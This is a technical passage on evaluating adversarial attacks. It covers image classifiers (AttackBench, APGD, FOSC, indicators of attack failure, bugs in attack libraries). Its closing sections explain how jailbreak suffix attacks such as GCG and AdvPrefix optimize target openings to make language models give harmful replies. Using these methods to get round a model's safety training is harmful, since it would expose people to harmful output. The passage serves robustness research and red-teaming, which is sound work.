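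For attacks with a fixed ε, such as APGD, AttackBench doubles or halves ε until it finds one value at which the attack succeeds and one at which it fails, then narrows the gap by binary search. The attack has to divide its budget among ten such trials.

The version of APGD that tries several target classes still ranked first under an ℓ∞ limit, with an optimality of 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. No attack reached 100% under any kind of limit, so combining attacks would have improved on every one of them.

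In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently perform best. Of these, only PDPGD and APGD are candidates for an ℓ∞ evaluation, because σ-zero minimizes the number of changed values and DDN minimizes the Euclidean length of the change.

Cinà and colleagues also conclude that shrinking the step size during a run helps, because none of the top-ranked attacks keeps it fixed. The evidence is weaker under an ℓ∞ limit. BIM, which repeats FGSM with a fixed step, scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10, only three points below the leader. On ImageNet it scored 98.0%, slightly above untargeted APGD.

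The choice of software sometimes mattered much more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all changes, APGD's optimality was 90.9% in the original code and about 26% in ART, a widely used library. ART's version makes five random starts by default, which used up the budget before the search could try smaller limits.

On ImageNet under an ℓ∞ limit, APGD scored 97.0% in one library and 39.1% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues point to the default loss, which is DLR in the library and cross-entropy in the original. The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because in Xie and colleagues' tests on 11 robust ImageNet models, the same change of loss changed the accuracy measured with APGD by less than one point on ten models and by about six points on the other.

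A high optimality score shows that an attack comes close to the best of the attacks in the benchmark, which may all be far from the true smallest change. AttackBench includes the Xiao model to test attacks on masked gradients, but it runs only gradient-based attacks, so the reference distances on that model may be much too large. If a later attack finds smaller distances, the scores of the existing attacks will fall without anyone rerunning those attacks.

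### When the model's answers are random

Some defences add randomness, so the model may give different answers to the same image. Counting any single error as a success then makes the model look less robust than it is. Suppose a model misclassifies an unaltered image 5% of the time. An evaluator who tests it 20 times will see at least one error with a probability of 64%, without having attacked it at all. More attacks and more restarts would keep lowering the measured accuracy even if none of them had any effect. (An automated judge that sometimes counts a failed attack on a language model as a success causes the same problem.)

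Croce and Hein ran the model five times on each adversarial example. For each test image, they kept the example that the model misclassified most often, whichever attack had produced it, and measured the model's accuracy on these examples.

When a model's predictions vary between runs, the evaluator should choose the most successful adversarial example for each input, then measure its success rate on fresh runs. If two examples each fool the model half the time, the one that does better over five runs will appear to fool it 62% of the time on average. Croce and Hein report that the best single attack left an ensemble by Wang and colleagues with 48.81% accuracy, while combining attacks left it with 45.56%. They don't specify whether they used fresh runs, so luck may explain part of the difference.

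Randomness also changes which attacks are useful. FAB returns points very close to the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct answer, so Croce and Hein left it out of their standard set-up for randomized defences. APGD with cross-entropy was the strongest single attack on all the randomized models. It keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the first error, which makes the error more likely to recur. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step to get a usable direction from a random model.

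### When the score does not split by image

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as "road" or "person", to every pixel. One common score is the share of pixels it labels correctly. An evaluator can calculate this share for each image under each attack and keep the lowest value. The evaluator has to choose between whole altered images because an attacker can submit only one version. Combining the pixels mislabeled under one attack with those mislabeled under another would give a score for an image that neither attack has found.

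The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), doesn't allow such a choice because it counts pixels over the whole test set instead of scoring each image. For each class, it divides the total number of correctly labelled pixels by the total number that belong to the class or that the model assigns to it. It then averages these ratios over the classes.

When a class's score is calculated from pixel counts summed over all images, the most damaging attack on one image depends on the results for the others. Suppose there are two images. On image 1, attack A leaves 50 correct pixels out of a union of 100 (50%), while attack B leaves 60 out of 150 (40%) because it also causes 50 false detections. If another attack has already reduced image 2 to 0 correct pixels out of 900, the total is 50/1,000 = 5.0% with A and 60/1,050 = 5.7% with B, so A does more damage. If image 2 is intact, with 900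 out of 900, the totals are 95.0% with A and 91.4% with B, so B does more damage.

With three attacks and 1,000 images, there are $3^{1000}$ possible selections. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, use a greedy search instead:

1. Start with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU on the test set, and use it for every image.
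2. Go through the images in random order, and switch an image to another attack whenever that lowers the total mIoU.
3. Repeat the second step until a full pass brings no improvement, which usually takes five to ten passes.

This takes very little time because the evaluator only needs each attack's pixel counts for each image. The search may stop before it finds the worst selection, so the result is again an upper bound.

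Their ensemble, SEA, contains three APGD attacks, each with 300 iterations and a different loss. Ordinary cross-entropy works badly because its gradient is largest on pixels the model already misclassifies. The gradient of the Jensen-Shannon loss vanishes on such pixels, and masked cross-entropy ignores them. A balanced version of masked cross-entropy gives more weight to pixels from rare classes, which matter more for mIoU. The table shows the results for a robust model on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, at ε = 8/255.

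| Attack | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 75.9% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 73.9% | 41.3% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 77.4% | 38.4% |
| SEA (all three) | 71.7% | 34.6% |

The balanced attack was the weakest by pixel accuracy but the strongest by mIoU. Combining the attacks lowered mIoU by another 3.8 points. SEA includes no gradient-free attack, and Croce and colleagues warn that it may overestimate the robustness of models with masked gradients.

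Another option is to change the score. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports mIoU for each image separately, so an evaluator can directly take each image's lowest score across the attacks. The average of these scores isn't comparable with the usual mIoU, because each image counts equally regardless of how many pixels of each class it contains.

### Several threat models

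In all the combinations above, the attacks search the same set $S(x)$, so adding an attack can only bring the measured accuracy closer to the true value for that set. This does not hold when the attacks are limited to different sets.

Suppose that in the ten-input example, A is limited to an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 and B to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within A's limit but gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, well over B's limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within B's limit but is about 16 times A's limit.

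The combined 20% is then an upper bound on accuracy against an attacker who can search the union of the two sets of allowed changes. The model's ℓ∞ robustness could still be 50%, because the changes that B found for inputs 6 to 8 may be outside the ℓ∞ limit. If one of them is within the limit, the evaluator can count it for ℓ∞ as well, regardless of which attack found it.

Measuring robustness to the union is reasonable when real attackers could use either kind of change. But a model's figure for the union can be compared only with other models' figures for the same union. The gap between 50% and 20% also doesn't show that attack A's search was poor.

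## Checking whether an attack has converged

A gradient attack usually stops when it runs out of iterations, whether or not it has searched well. If it fails on an image, an evaluator can ask whether the loss has stopped rising, whether the final point is near a local maximum, and whether a better point exists elsewhere in $S(x)$.

Suppose an attack can change one pixel value by up to 8 levels in either direction. The margin loss has a local maximum of −0.4 at a change of +5, where the model is still correct, and reaches 0.3 at −8, where the model is wrong. An attack with steps of 2 might alternate between +4 and +6, so its loss stops rising without reaching the local maximum. Smaller steps would take it to +5, but it would still miss the error at −8.

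| Question | Useful checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Has the loss stopped rising? | Loss curve, doubling the iterations | The attack may be cycling or unable to move |
| Is the point near a local maximum? | First-order stationarity measure | The gradient may be zero, or a higher peak may exist |
| Could a better point exist elsewhere? | Larger limits, other attacks, planted examples | The attack may pass and still miss errors |

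A check on the third question can show that an attack has missed something, but not that nothing is left to find.

### Has the loss stopped rising?

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to double the number of iterations and verify that the attack doesn't succeed more often. As an example of this check, the table shows robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 after different numbers of PGD steps for models that Shafahi and colleagues trained with logit squeezing.

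| Model | 7 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | – | 49.73% | 45.33% | 42.36% | – | 41.58% | 40.94% |
| CIFAR-100, squeezing | 37.08% | 30.91% | – | 26.47% | 26.00% | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 20.08% | 17.08% | – | 16.49% | 16.50% | – | – |

On the CIFAR-10 model, going from 20 to 40 steps lowers accuracy by 4.4 points, so the 20-step attack had not converged. On CIFAR-100, the attack converges more slowly on the squeezed model than on the adversarially trained one. The squeezed model's lead in accuracy therefore shrinks from 17.0 points with 7 steps to 9.5 with 200.

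Checking whether more steps change the result doesn't detect an attack that can't move. If every gradient entry is zero, as almost all of them were on the Atzmon model, the attack ends at the same point after 1,000 steps as after one. The check also doesn't detect fixed-step PGD cycling around a peak, because the cycling makes the attack level off early.

A loss curve shows the same thing in more detail, but the height at which it levels off is hard to interpret. A mean cross-entropy of 0.4 could come from 100 correctly classified images with a loss of 0.4 each, or from 90 images with a loss of 0.1 and ten with a loss of 3.1, in which case the model misclassifies the last ten.

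*Geometry Is Not Robustness* tests whether such curves can distinguish robust models from weak ones. It compares small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, including two trained adversarially, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. Under 20 steps of PGD, the mean loss on both rose smoothly, levelled off and ended at similar values, 0.388 and 0.440. But their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%.

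This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two models have similar robust accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%) and similar losses are unsurprising. The study also recorded attacks at ε = 0.2, which would have made a fair comparison, but it presents only the curves for 0.1. Its results therefore show that a smooth curve at one limit doesn't reveal a model's robustness at a larger one, but not that two models with very different robustness have similar curves under the same attack.

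The study also measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust model, trained at 0.2. Poorly aligned gradients early in a run are therefore not a reliable sign that a defence is weak.

The study's preferred measure is the number of steps the attack needs before the model first misclassifies each image. This measures the attack's speed, but it can't show whether a better attack would have broken the images that survived all 20 steps.

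Plots of the loss around an image have a similar weakness when they use random directions. Random changes to an image barely affect a model's output, so the loss surface tends to look smooth whether or not the model masks its gradients. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around eight images along two random directions and took the smooth surfaces as evidence against gradient masking. In another of their plots, the loss changed a lot along the sign of the gradient and very little along a random direction.

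### Is the point near a local maximum?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced a measure of how far an attack is from a local maximum. They call it the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an image $x$, a current point $x'$ and the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x'$, it is

$$c(x') = \max_{\|u - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle u - x',\, g\rangle = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x' - x,\, g\rangle.$$

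The angle brackets denote the dot product, and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The measure estimates how much more the loss would rise if the gradient stayed constant and the attack moved to the best allowed point. It is never negative, and lower values mean better convergence.

The closed form follows because each pixel value can be treated separately. The best move for a value is to the edge of its range that the gradient points toward, so it contributes its distance from that edge times the absolute value of its gradient entry. The table shows the calculation for three pixel values with ε = 8 levels.

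| Change so far | Gradient entry | Best edge | Distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | 0.5 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| +3 | −0.2 | −8 | 11 | 2.2 |
| −2 | 0 | either | – | 0 |

The formula gives the same total. The first term is 8 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 5.6, the second is 8 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 3.4, and the difference is 2.2. The attack has finished moving the first value but has moved the second in the wrong direction, at least according to the current gradient.

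FOSC is zero when every pixel value either has a zero gradient entry or is already at the edge of its allowed range that the gradient points toward. If all the values are at those edges with nonzero gradients, the point is a true local maximum. A gradient of zero is much weaker evidence, because the point could also be a minimum or lie in a flat region where the model masks its gradients. In such a region, an attack that never moves from its starting point still gets a FOSC of zero, the best possible score.

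Unlike the loss, FOSC has the same target, zero, on every image. Wang and colleagues followed 20 adversarial examples through a PGD attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. FOSC fell consistently toward zero, while the losses levelled off at widely different values. They also sorted the attacked test images into 20 groups by FOSC, and accuracy was lower in the groups with lower FOSC. Because this compares different images, it doesn't prove that optimizing the attack further on a given image would make the model misclassify it.

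They also found FOSC useful for comparing training attacks. When they varied the step size used in adversarial training, the final losses had nearly the same distribution in every case, but the FOSC values differed. The most robust models came from the step sizes that gave more FOSC values near zero.

Comparing FOSC across different models is riskier because it scales with the gradient. A very confident model has a tiny cross-entropy gradient and so a tiny FOSC, even if the attack has put every input value at the wrong edge of its allowed range. Dividing FOSC by its largest possible value, $2\epsilon\|g\|_1$, removes this dependence on scale. In the example, this gives 2.2/11.2, or about 20%. The division fails when the gradient is zero, but that failure at least makes the problem visible.

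The closed form also leaves out the limits on valid pixel values. A value that starts at 252 can rise only to 255, but the formula allows it to reach 260. Once the value is at 255, a gradient entry of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to FOSC, although the attack can't raise the value any further. Taking the maximum over the real set $S(x)$ avoids this.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) uses a high FOSC as a sign that the loss surface is rugged. For a single input value, it argues that if every gradient pointed the same way and the steps were long enough in total, the attack would end at the edge of its allowed range with a FOSC of zero. A positive FOSC therefore means that the gradient changed direction. But this also happens on a smooth surface with a single peak inside the range, where PGD steps back and forth over the peak. An evaluator should try smaller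 steps before concluding that the surface is rugged.

### Could a better point exist elsewhere?

Carlini and colleagues' checklist includes three simple tests that can reveal missed adversarial examples. One is to plot robust accuracy against ε, the limit on how much the attack can change an input. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows. If measured accuracy rises, the attack must have missed examples at the larger limit.

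A flat stretch in the curve may also mean that the attack is too weak. Rajhans and Khawarey's PGD attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change an input value by at most 0.10. Raising ε from 0.10 to 0.30 doesn't allow it to make larger changes, so the curve should flatten over that range. This check would miss an attack that is too weak at every ε but still improves as ε grows.

Another test is to remove the limit on how much the attack may change an image. An attacker who can change every pixel by any amount can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so the attack should eventually succeed on every image. This test catches attacks with useless gradients. For example, a later study ran PGD with cross-entropy against defensive distillation on ten images without a limit, and the attack failed on all of them.

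Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed CIFAR-10 model passes both of these tests. Its accuracy fell to 14.48% at ε = 50/255, 2.07% at 100/255 and 0.00% at 255/255, and they concluded that the attack was working properly. But the 20-step attack at 8/255 had clearly not converged. Errors are plentiful when the attack has no limit, so they are much easier to find than errors close to the original image.

The remaining test is whether an iterative attack lowers accuracy more than FGSM does. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that in the original evaluation of Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, accuracy was higher under 100 iterations of PGD than under one FGSM step, so PGD was missing adversarial examples that FGSM found. But the squeezed CIFAR-10 model also passes this test, with an accuracy of 72.08% under FGSM and 52.30% under 20-step PGD, both using cross-entropy.

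These tests are useful for finding mistakes, but papers sometimes use them to argue that no mistake exists. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), for example, runs several of them "to rule out obfuscated gradients". It finds that iterative attacks beat single-step ones and that attack success increases with ε. These results make gradient masking less likely but can't rule it out. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy their whole checklist, and that some of the strongest defences don't meet every item.

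A gradient-free attack can also reveal that a gradient search has failed. RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks do. This check would flag the Xiao model, for example. It won't catch every flawed evaluation, because Square Attack's random search may fail on the same images.

### Planting an adversarial example

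When an attack fails on an image in an ordinary evaluation, nobody knows whether the image has an adversarial example. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) changes the model so that one must exist, then checks whether the attack finds it.

The test replaces the network's final layer with a two-class layer. For each test image, the evaluator trains this layer to put points close to the image in one class and at least one chosen point within the allowed limit in the other, which makes the chosen point an adversarial example. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the modified model, adapting it to two classes where necessary, and records the share of images on which the attack finds any error.

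In one published evaluation, the attack succeeded on only 4% of images, although an adversarial example existed for every one. The attack had not properly frozen some of the network's layers. Freezing them and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the success rate to 100%. Another attack, on a defence that also tries to detect adversarial inputs, scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on an inverted version. Its replacement combined two objectives: fooling the classifier and making the image's internal features look like those of a normal image.

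A low score is strong evidence that the attack is weak, but it doesn't show that the original defence is weak, because a better attack might also fail against it. A high score is less informative, since the paper identifies some flawed evaluations that pass.

The test's new final layer may remove the problem that made the original attack fail, such as extreme logits that saturate cross-entropy. The test also has only two classes, so an attack can't spend iterations on the wrong target class. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so an evaluator who used it has to substitute another loss, which makes the tested attack slightly different from the original. The planted example must also be hard enough to find, because if random noise usually succeeds, a high score is little evidence that the gradient search works.

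### Six indicators and their remedies

Tramèr and colleagues found that 13 defences published after the 2019 checklist still had flawed evaluations. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes six indicators that a program can check automatically, each with a remedy.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | Use an approximate derivative for the component responsible |
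| 2. Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the loss over random changes |
| 3. Silent success | The attack visits an adversarial example but returns a point that isn't one | Return the best point visited |
| 4. Incomplete optimization | At least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss comes in the last ten iterations | Change the step size or add iterations |
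| 5. Transfer failure | The attack breaks a substitute model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| 6. Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a limit on the change | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on a few images before running the attack, so that neither problem affects the full evaluation. After the attack, the evaluator checks indicators 3 to 5, fixes any problems and repeats the attack on the affected images. The sixth indicator is for attacks that still fail when no other indicator explains why.

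Indicator 4 checks whether the loss has stopped improving. If the best loss improves by 4.0 over 100 iterations and by 0.2 over the last ten, those ten account for 5% of the total improvement, and the indicator triggers. In a ten-step attack, the last ten iterations are the whole run, so they account for 100% of the improvement if the loss improves at all, and the indicator shows only that the run was short.

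The ratio can also be perfect when the attack is useless. On defensive distillation, it was exactly zero because the attack's gradients had vanished, and measured robust accuracy was still 95%. Indicators 1 and 6 detected the problem.

Silent success is purely an error in the code. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD implementations of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, which they describe as the four most used Python libraries for adversarial examples. All four implementations returned only the last point of the run, so they could discard an adversarial example found earlier.

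The original attack on the Xiao model had silent successes on 23% of the test images, meaning that it found an error but didn't keep it. The attack left accuracy at 67%. Keeping those errors would have lowered accuracy to about 44% without any more searching. An attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, also had silent successes on 12% of the programs.

Pintor and colleagues replicated seven evaluations, used the indicators to find what was wrong, and fixed the attacks. They tested each model on 100 inputs, so one percentage point corresponds to one input.

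| Defence | Indicators | Original attack | APGD, CE | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble by Pang and colleagues (2019) | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" (detector) | 4, 6 | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
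| JPEG compression | 1, 5 | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (detector) | 4, 6 | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

No indicator triggered in two evaluations considered sound. In these, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for an undefended network and 48% for an adversarially trained one.

The Pang ensemble shows the effect of a single repair. The original attack took ten steps of 0.003, so it could change a pixel value by at most 0.030, just short of the 0.031 limit. Increasing the number of steps to 100 lowered accuracy from 48% to 0%. Most of the other repairs changed several things at once, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed.

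The original attacks on the two detectors used the raw gradient in PGD instead of its sign, and the gradients were too small to move the image far enough. APGD with cross-entropy fixed this, but APGD with DLR remained much weaker, even though DLR was designed to avoid problems with scale. Deep neural rejection gives nearly equal scores to every class on inputs unlike its training data, so the denominator of DLR becomes extremely small and the loss saturates.

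The repaired attack on the Xiao model still triggered indicators 4 and 6 on some images, which suggests that 9% is too high. That figure is close to the 8.0% that Croce and Hein obtained with a long run of Square Attack, though on different test samples.

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six published robust classifiers. The unconstrained attack failed on two to five of ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth, a model by Stutz and colleagues. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable.

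That conclusion is too strong if it means the reported accuracies are far off. An attack can be badly tuned for an unlimited search and still work well at 8/255. Under APGD with cross-entropy, the indicator triggered on four of ten images for the Carmon model and two of ten for the MMA model. But in Croce and Hein's tests, AutoAttack lowered the Carmon model's accuracy by only about two points more than APGD with cross-entropy did, and the MMA model's by about eight points more. Ten images are too few for a precise comparison, but these results give no reason to treat the failure rate as a measure of how much an attack overestimates robustness.

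### Programming errors in attack libraries

Silent success shows that a sound algorithm can give a false result because of its code. AttackBench, which scores attacks by how close they come to the smallest known changes, also exposed errors in several libraries. Cinà and colleagues list five:

- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes if its initialization fails to produce a misclassified starting point for every image.
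- Torchattacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch if a class label equals the number of classes.
- Torchattacks' FAB crashes under an ℓ1 limit because the code has no case for it.
- Foolbox's FMN can crash during projection under an ℓ0 limit, which restricts how many values may change.
- ART's version of JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, has no untargeted mode.

The last is a missing feature. The other four stop the program, which wastes time but is unlikely to produce a false robustness figure, because the evaluator gets no figure.

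Code that runs to the end but does something slightly different from what the evaluator expects is more dangerous than code that crashes. ART's default of five random starts and differences in the default loss affected AttackBench's results this way. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits in separate backward passes, although one pass through their difference would be enough, so they complete fewer search iterations under a fixed budget of passes.

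The unconstrained test can also reveal faults in attack code. With no limit on perturbation size, Foolbox's Brendel–Bethge attack found adversarial examples for only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on how it measured the perturbation. Other attacks reached 100% on the same models, so the models' robustness can't explain the failures. The attack is supposed to start at a misclassified point and move toward the original image, which suggests that it often failed to find a valid starting point.

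Carlini and colleagues recommend testing new attack code on defences that other attacks have already broken, or on models with a deliberate flaw. A failure there reveals a fault in the attack before the evaluator uses it on an unfamiliar defence. They also recommend comparing baseline results with earlier work. Sabre's evaluation reported 30% accuracy for PGD-based adversarial training at ε = 0.3, where earlier work had found more than 90%. A faulty baseline is a much more likely explanation than a stronger attack, because the attack used was no stronger than FGSM on Sabre. The faulty baseline would have made Sabre look better by comparison.

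## What attacks on language models optimize

An evaluator can tell whether an attack on an image classifier worked just by checking which class has the highest logit. A language model produces a whole reply, and an attack meant to extract harmful content succeeds only if the reply contains that content. Most such attacks, however, optimize only the probability that the reply begins with one fixed phrase. Their results therefore depend on how often that phrase leads to a harmful answer, as well as on how well the attack searches.

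### From pixels to tokens

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Each position in a reply is like a classification problem with one class per token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

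In the usual threat model, the attacker adds a short suffix to a request that the model would normally refuse. The attacker may use almost any tokens up to a fixed number, so there is no ε. Du, Fang and colleagues point out in *TrapSuffix* (2026) that 20 tokens from a vocabulary of over 100,000 allow more than 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes.

An attack can't change a token slightly, the way it can change a pixel value by one level. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used attack from 2023, therefore uses gradients only to shortlist promising single-token swaps. It then runs the model on several hundred of the resulting suffixes and keeps the one with the lowest loss. PGD on images needs only the signs of the gradient, whereas GCG also compares loss values, so a loss that ranks two suffixes wrongly can make GCG keep the worse one even if the loss's gradient is sound.

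Evaluators report the attack success rate, the share of requests for which a judge, usually another language model, rates the reply as harmful. A higher rate means a less robust model, the reverse of robust accuracy. If the judge makes no mistakes, the measured rate is a lower bound on the rate the best possible attack would achieve.

### The target string

Ideally, an attack would maximize the total probability of all harmful replies to a request. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) calls this the oracle objective. Nobody can compute it, because there are far too many possible harmful replies. The attacker could instead generate one reply per suffix and have a judge label it harmful or not. But as *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) explains, a yes-or-no verdict gives little information about which failed attempts came closest.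 Like an image model's classification error, the verdict usually stays the same when the input changes slightly.

The usual surrogate is the cross-entropy of a target string, an affirmative opening that agrees to help and restates the request. For a suffix $x$ and target tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The attack minimizes this sum, which makes it a targeted attack at every position of the opening at once. The probability of the whole opening is $e^{-L}$.

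The probability of a harmful reply, however, has two parts. Writing $T$ for the event that the reply begins with the target string,

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(T)\,P(\text{harmful} \mid T) + P(\text{not } T)\,P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{not } T).$$

The loss measures only $P(T)$. Suppose one suffix makes the opening 90% likely, but only a tenth of the replies that begin this way are harmful and no other replies are. The model then gives a harmful reply 9% of the time. Another suffix makes the opening 5% likely, but half of the replies that begin differently are harmful, so the model gives a harmful reply about 48% of the time. The loss is 0.11 for the first suffix and 3.00 for the second, so the attack would choose the first, even though it produces harmful replies far less often.

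*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google. GCG found a suffix that made the target opening more than 60% likely, but the model still completed the reply harmlessly.

### An example with three target tokens

The loss can also mislead about the opening itself. Suppose the target string has three tokens. With suffix A, their probabilities are 0.40, 0.99 and 0.99, and a rival first token has probability 0.50. With suffix B, they are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. In all other cases, suppose a single rival token gets the remaining probability.

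| | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.94 | 1.62 |
| Greedy decoding produces the opening | No | Yes |
| Chance of the opening under sampling | 39% | 20% |
| Margin loss, counted only where positive | 0.22 | 0 |
| Margin loss with a required lead of 5 | 6.03 | 13.99 |
| Cross-entropy above the 60% clamp | 0.41 | 0.09 |

A has the lower cross-entropy, but greedy decoding picks the rival first token and never reaches the two tokens with probability 0.99. With B, every target token has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding writes the whole opening. Cross-entropy ranks the two correctly for random sampling, where A produces the opening twice as often as B. The mismatch arises when an evaluator optimizes cross-entropy but scores only the greedy reply, as Geisler's and Zhu's groups both do.

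A token-level margin loss applies the CW loss from image attacks at each position, subtracting the target token's logit from the highest logit among the other tokens. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the loss for A's first token is log(0.50/0.40), or 0.22. This is positive, so greedy decoding would pick the wrong token, while B's values are all negative.

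This helps only if the loss ignores tokens that are already in the lead. If the attack added up the margins, A would score −8.97 and B −1.01, because the large leads at A's second and third tokens would outweigh the failure at its first. A loss that requires a large lead has the same problem. In the usual form, with a required lead of 5, each position contributes max(0, margin + 5). B then scores worse than A because none of B's leads is close to 5.

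Clamped cross-entropy also stops an attack from optimizing tokens that are already likely. Once a token's probability passes a threshold, such as 60%, raising it further no longer lowers the loss. Greedy decoding will choose a token with 60% probability because no other token can be more likely. In the example, the clamp leaves only the first token to improve, and B is closer.

### Likely openings, harmless replies

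Zhu and colleagues measured how often the opening fails to lead to a harmful answer. They attacked four open models with GCG using 50 requests and labelled 800 replies by hand. They sorted the failures into direct refusals, incomplete replies that offer little beyond the opening, and unfaithful replies that are off topic, vague or unrealistic.

About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused, while Gemma-2 rarely refused outright and usually wrote the opening, then something harmless. Across the four models, attacks that reached a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful replies, and the failure rate stayed above 80%.

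They then skipped the search and wrote the target opening directly into the start of the reply, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, and let the model continue. Refusals disappeared, but the overall failure rate stayed high. This is strong evidence that better optimization of the usual target would not have been enough. A perfect suffix might still give a different result, because it may also change what the model writes after the opening.

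Zhu and colleagues found a second problem, which they call overconstraint. The usual target has the same wording for every model, although models begin their replies differently. When the researchers replaced the target's first words with ones Llama-3 uses more often, GCG reached lower losses and higher success rates. Some of Llama-3's apparent robustness had come from target wording that was unnatural for it.

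### Choosing a target string for each model

AdvPrefix keeps the cross-entropy loss and changes the target. For each request, Zhu and colleagues generate many candidate openings with models that have no safety training or have lost it. They then score each candidate on two criteria:

1. How often does the attacked model complete the opening with a harmful answer, over 25 sampled completions?
2. How likely is the opening before the attack starts?

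The combined score is 20 times the logarithm of the harmful share, minus the initial cross-entropy. The weight of 20 puts great emphasis on what follows the opening. With natural logarithms, halving the harmful share lowers the score by 20 × 0.69, or 13.9. To get the same score, an opening that leads to harm half as often must start out about a million times more likely.

The table gives the attack success rate of GCG with the usual target and with one selected target. In the last column, the attack writes the whole prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request.

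| Model | 20-token suffix | 40-token suffix | Whole 40-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0% → 24.0% | 26.1% → 38.6% | 42.1% → 72.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.8% → 54.6% | 16.4% → 69.7% | 14.1% → 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8% → 45.0% | 16.5% → 53.5% | 47.0% → 58.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 11.2% → 42.0% | 9.5% → 51.0% | 7.4% → 51.2% |

Doubling the suffix length gives the search more freedom. With the usual target, this helped on Llama-2 but hardly at all on the three newer models, as would be expected if the objective was the bottleneck. With selected targets, the longer suffix added 9 to 15 points on all four models.

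Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to select the targets and to score the attacks, so part of the gain could come from fitting that judge. They report similar relative improvements with three other judges, so fitting the judge is unlikely to be the main explanation.

They also tried four target openings at once by minimizing $-\log \sum_k p(T_k \mid x)$, which falls when any of the openings becomes more likely. If two openings each have a probability of 0.3, the loss is 0.51, compared with 1.20 for either one alone. On Llama-3.1 this raised success by a further 15 points with the shorter suffix and 7.5 with the longer one. On the other models it changed success by at most 2.3 points in either direction.

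### Matching another model or its internal states

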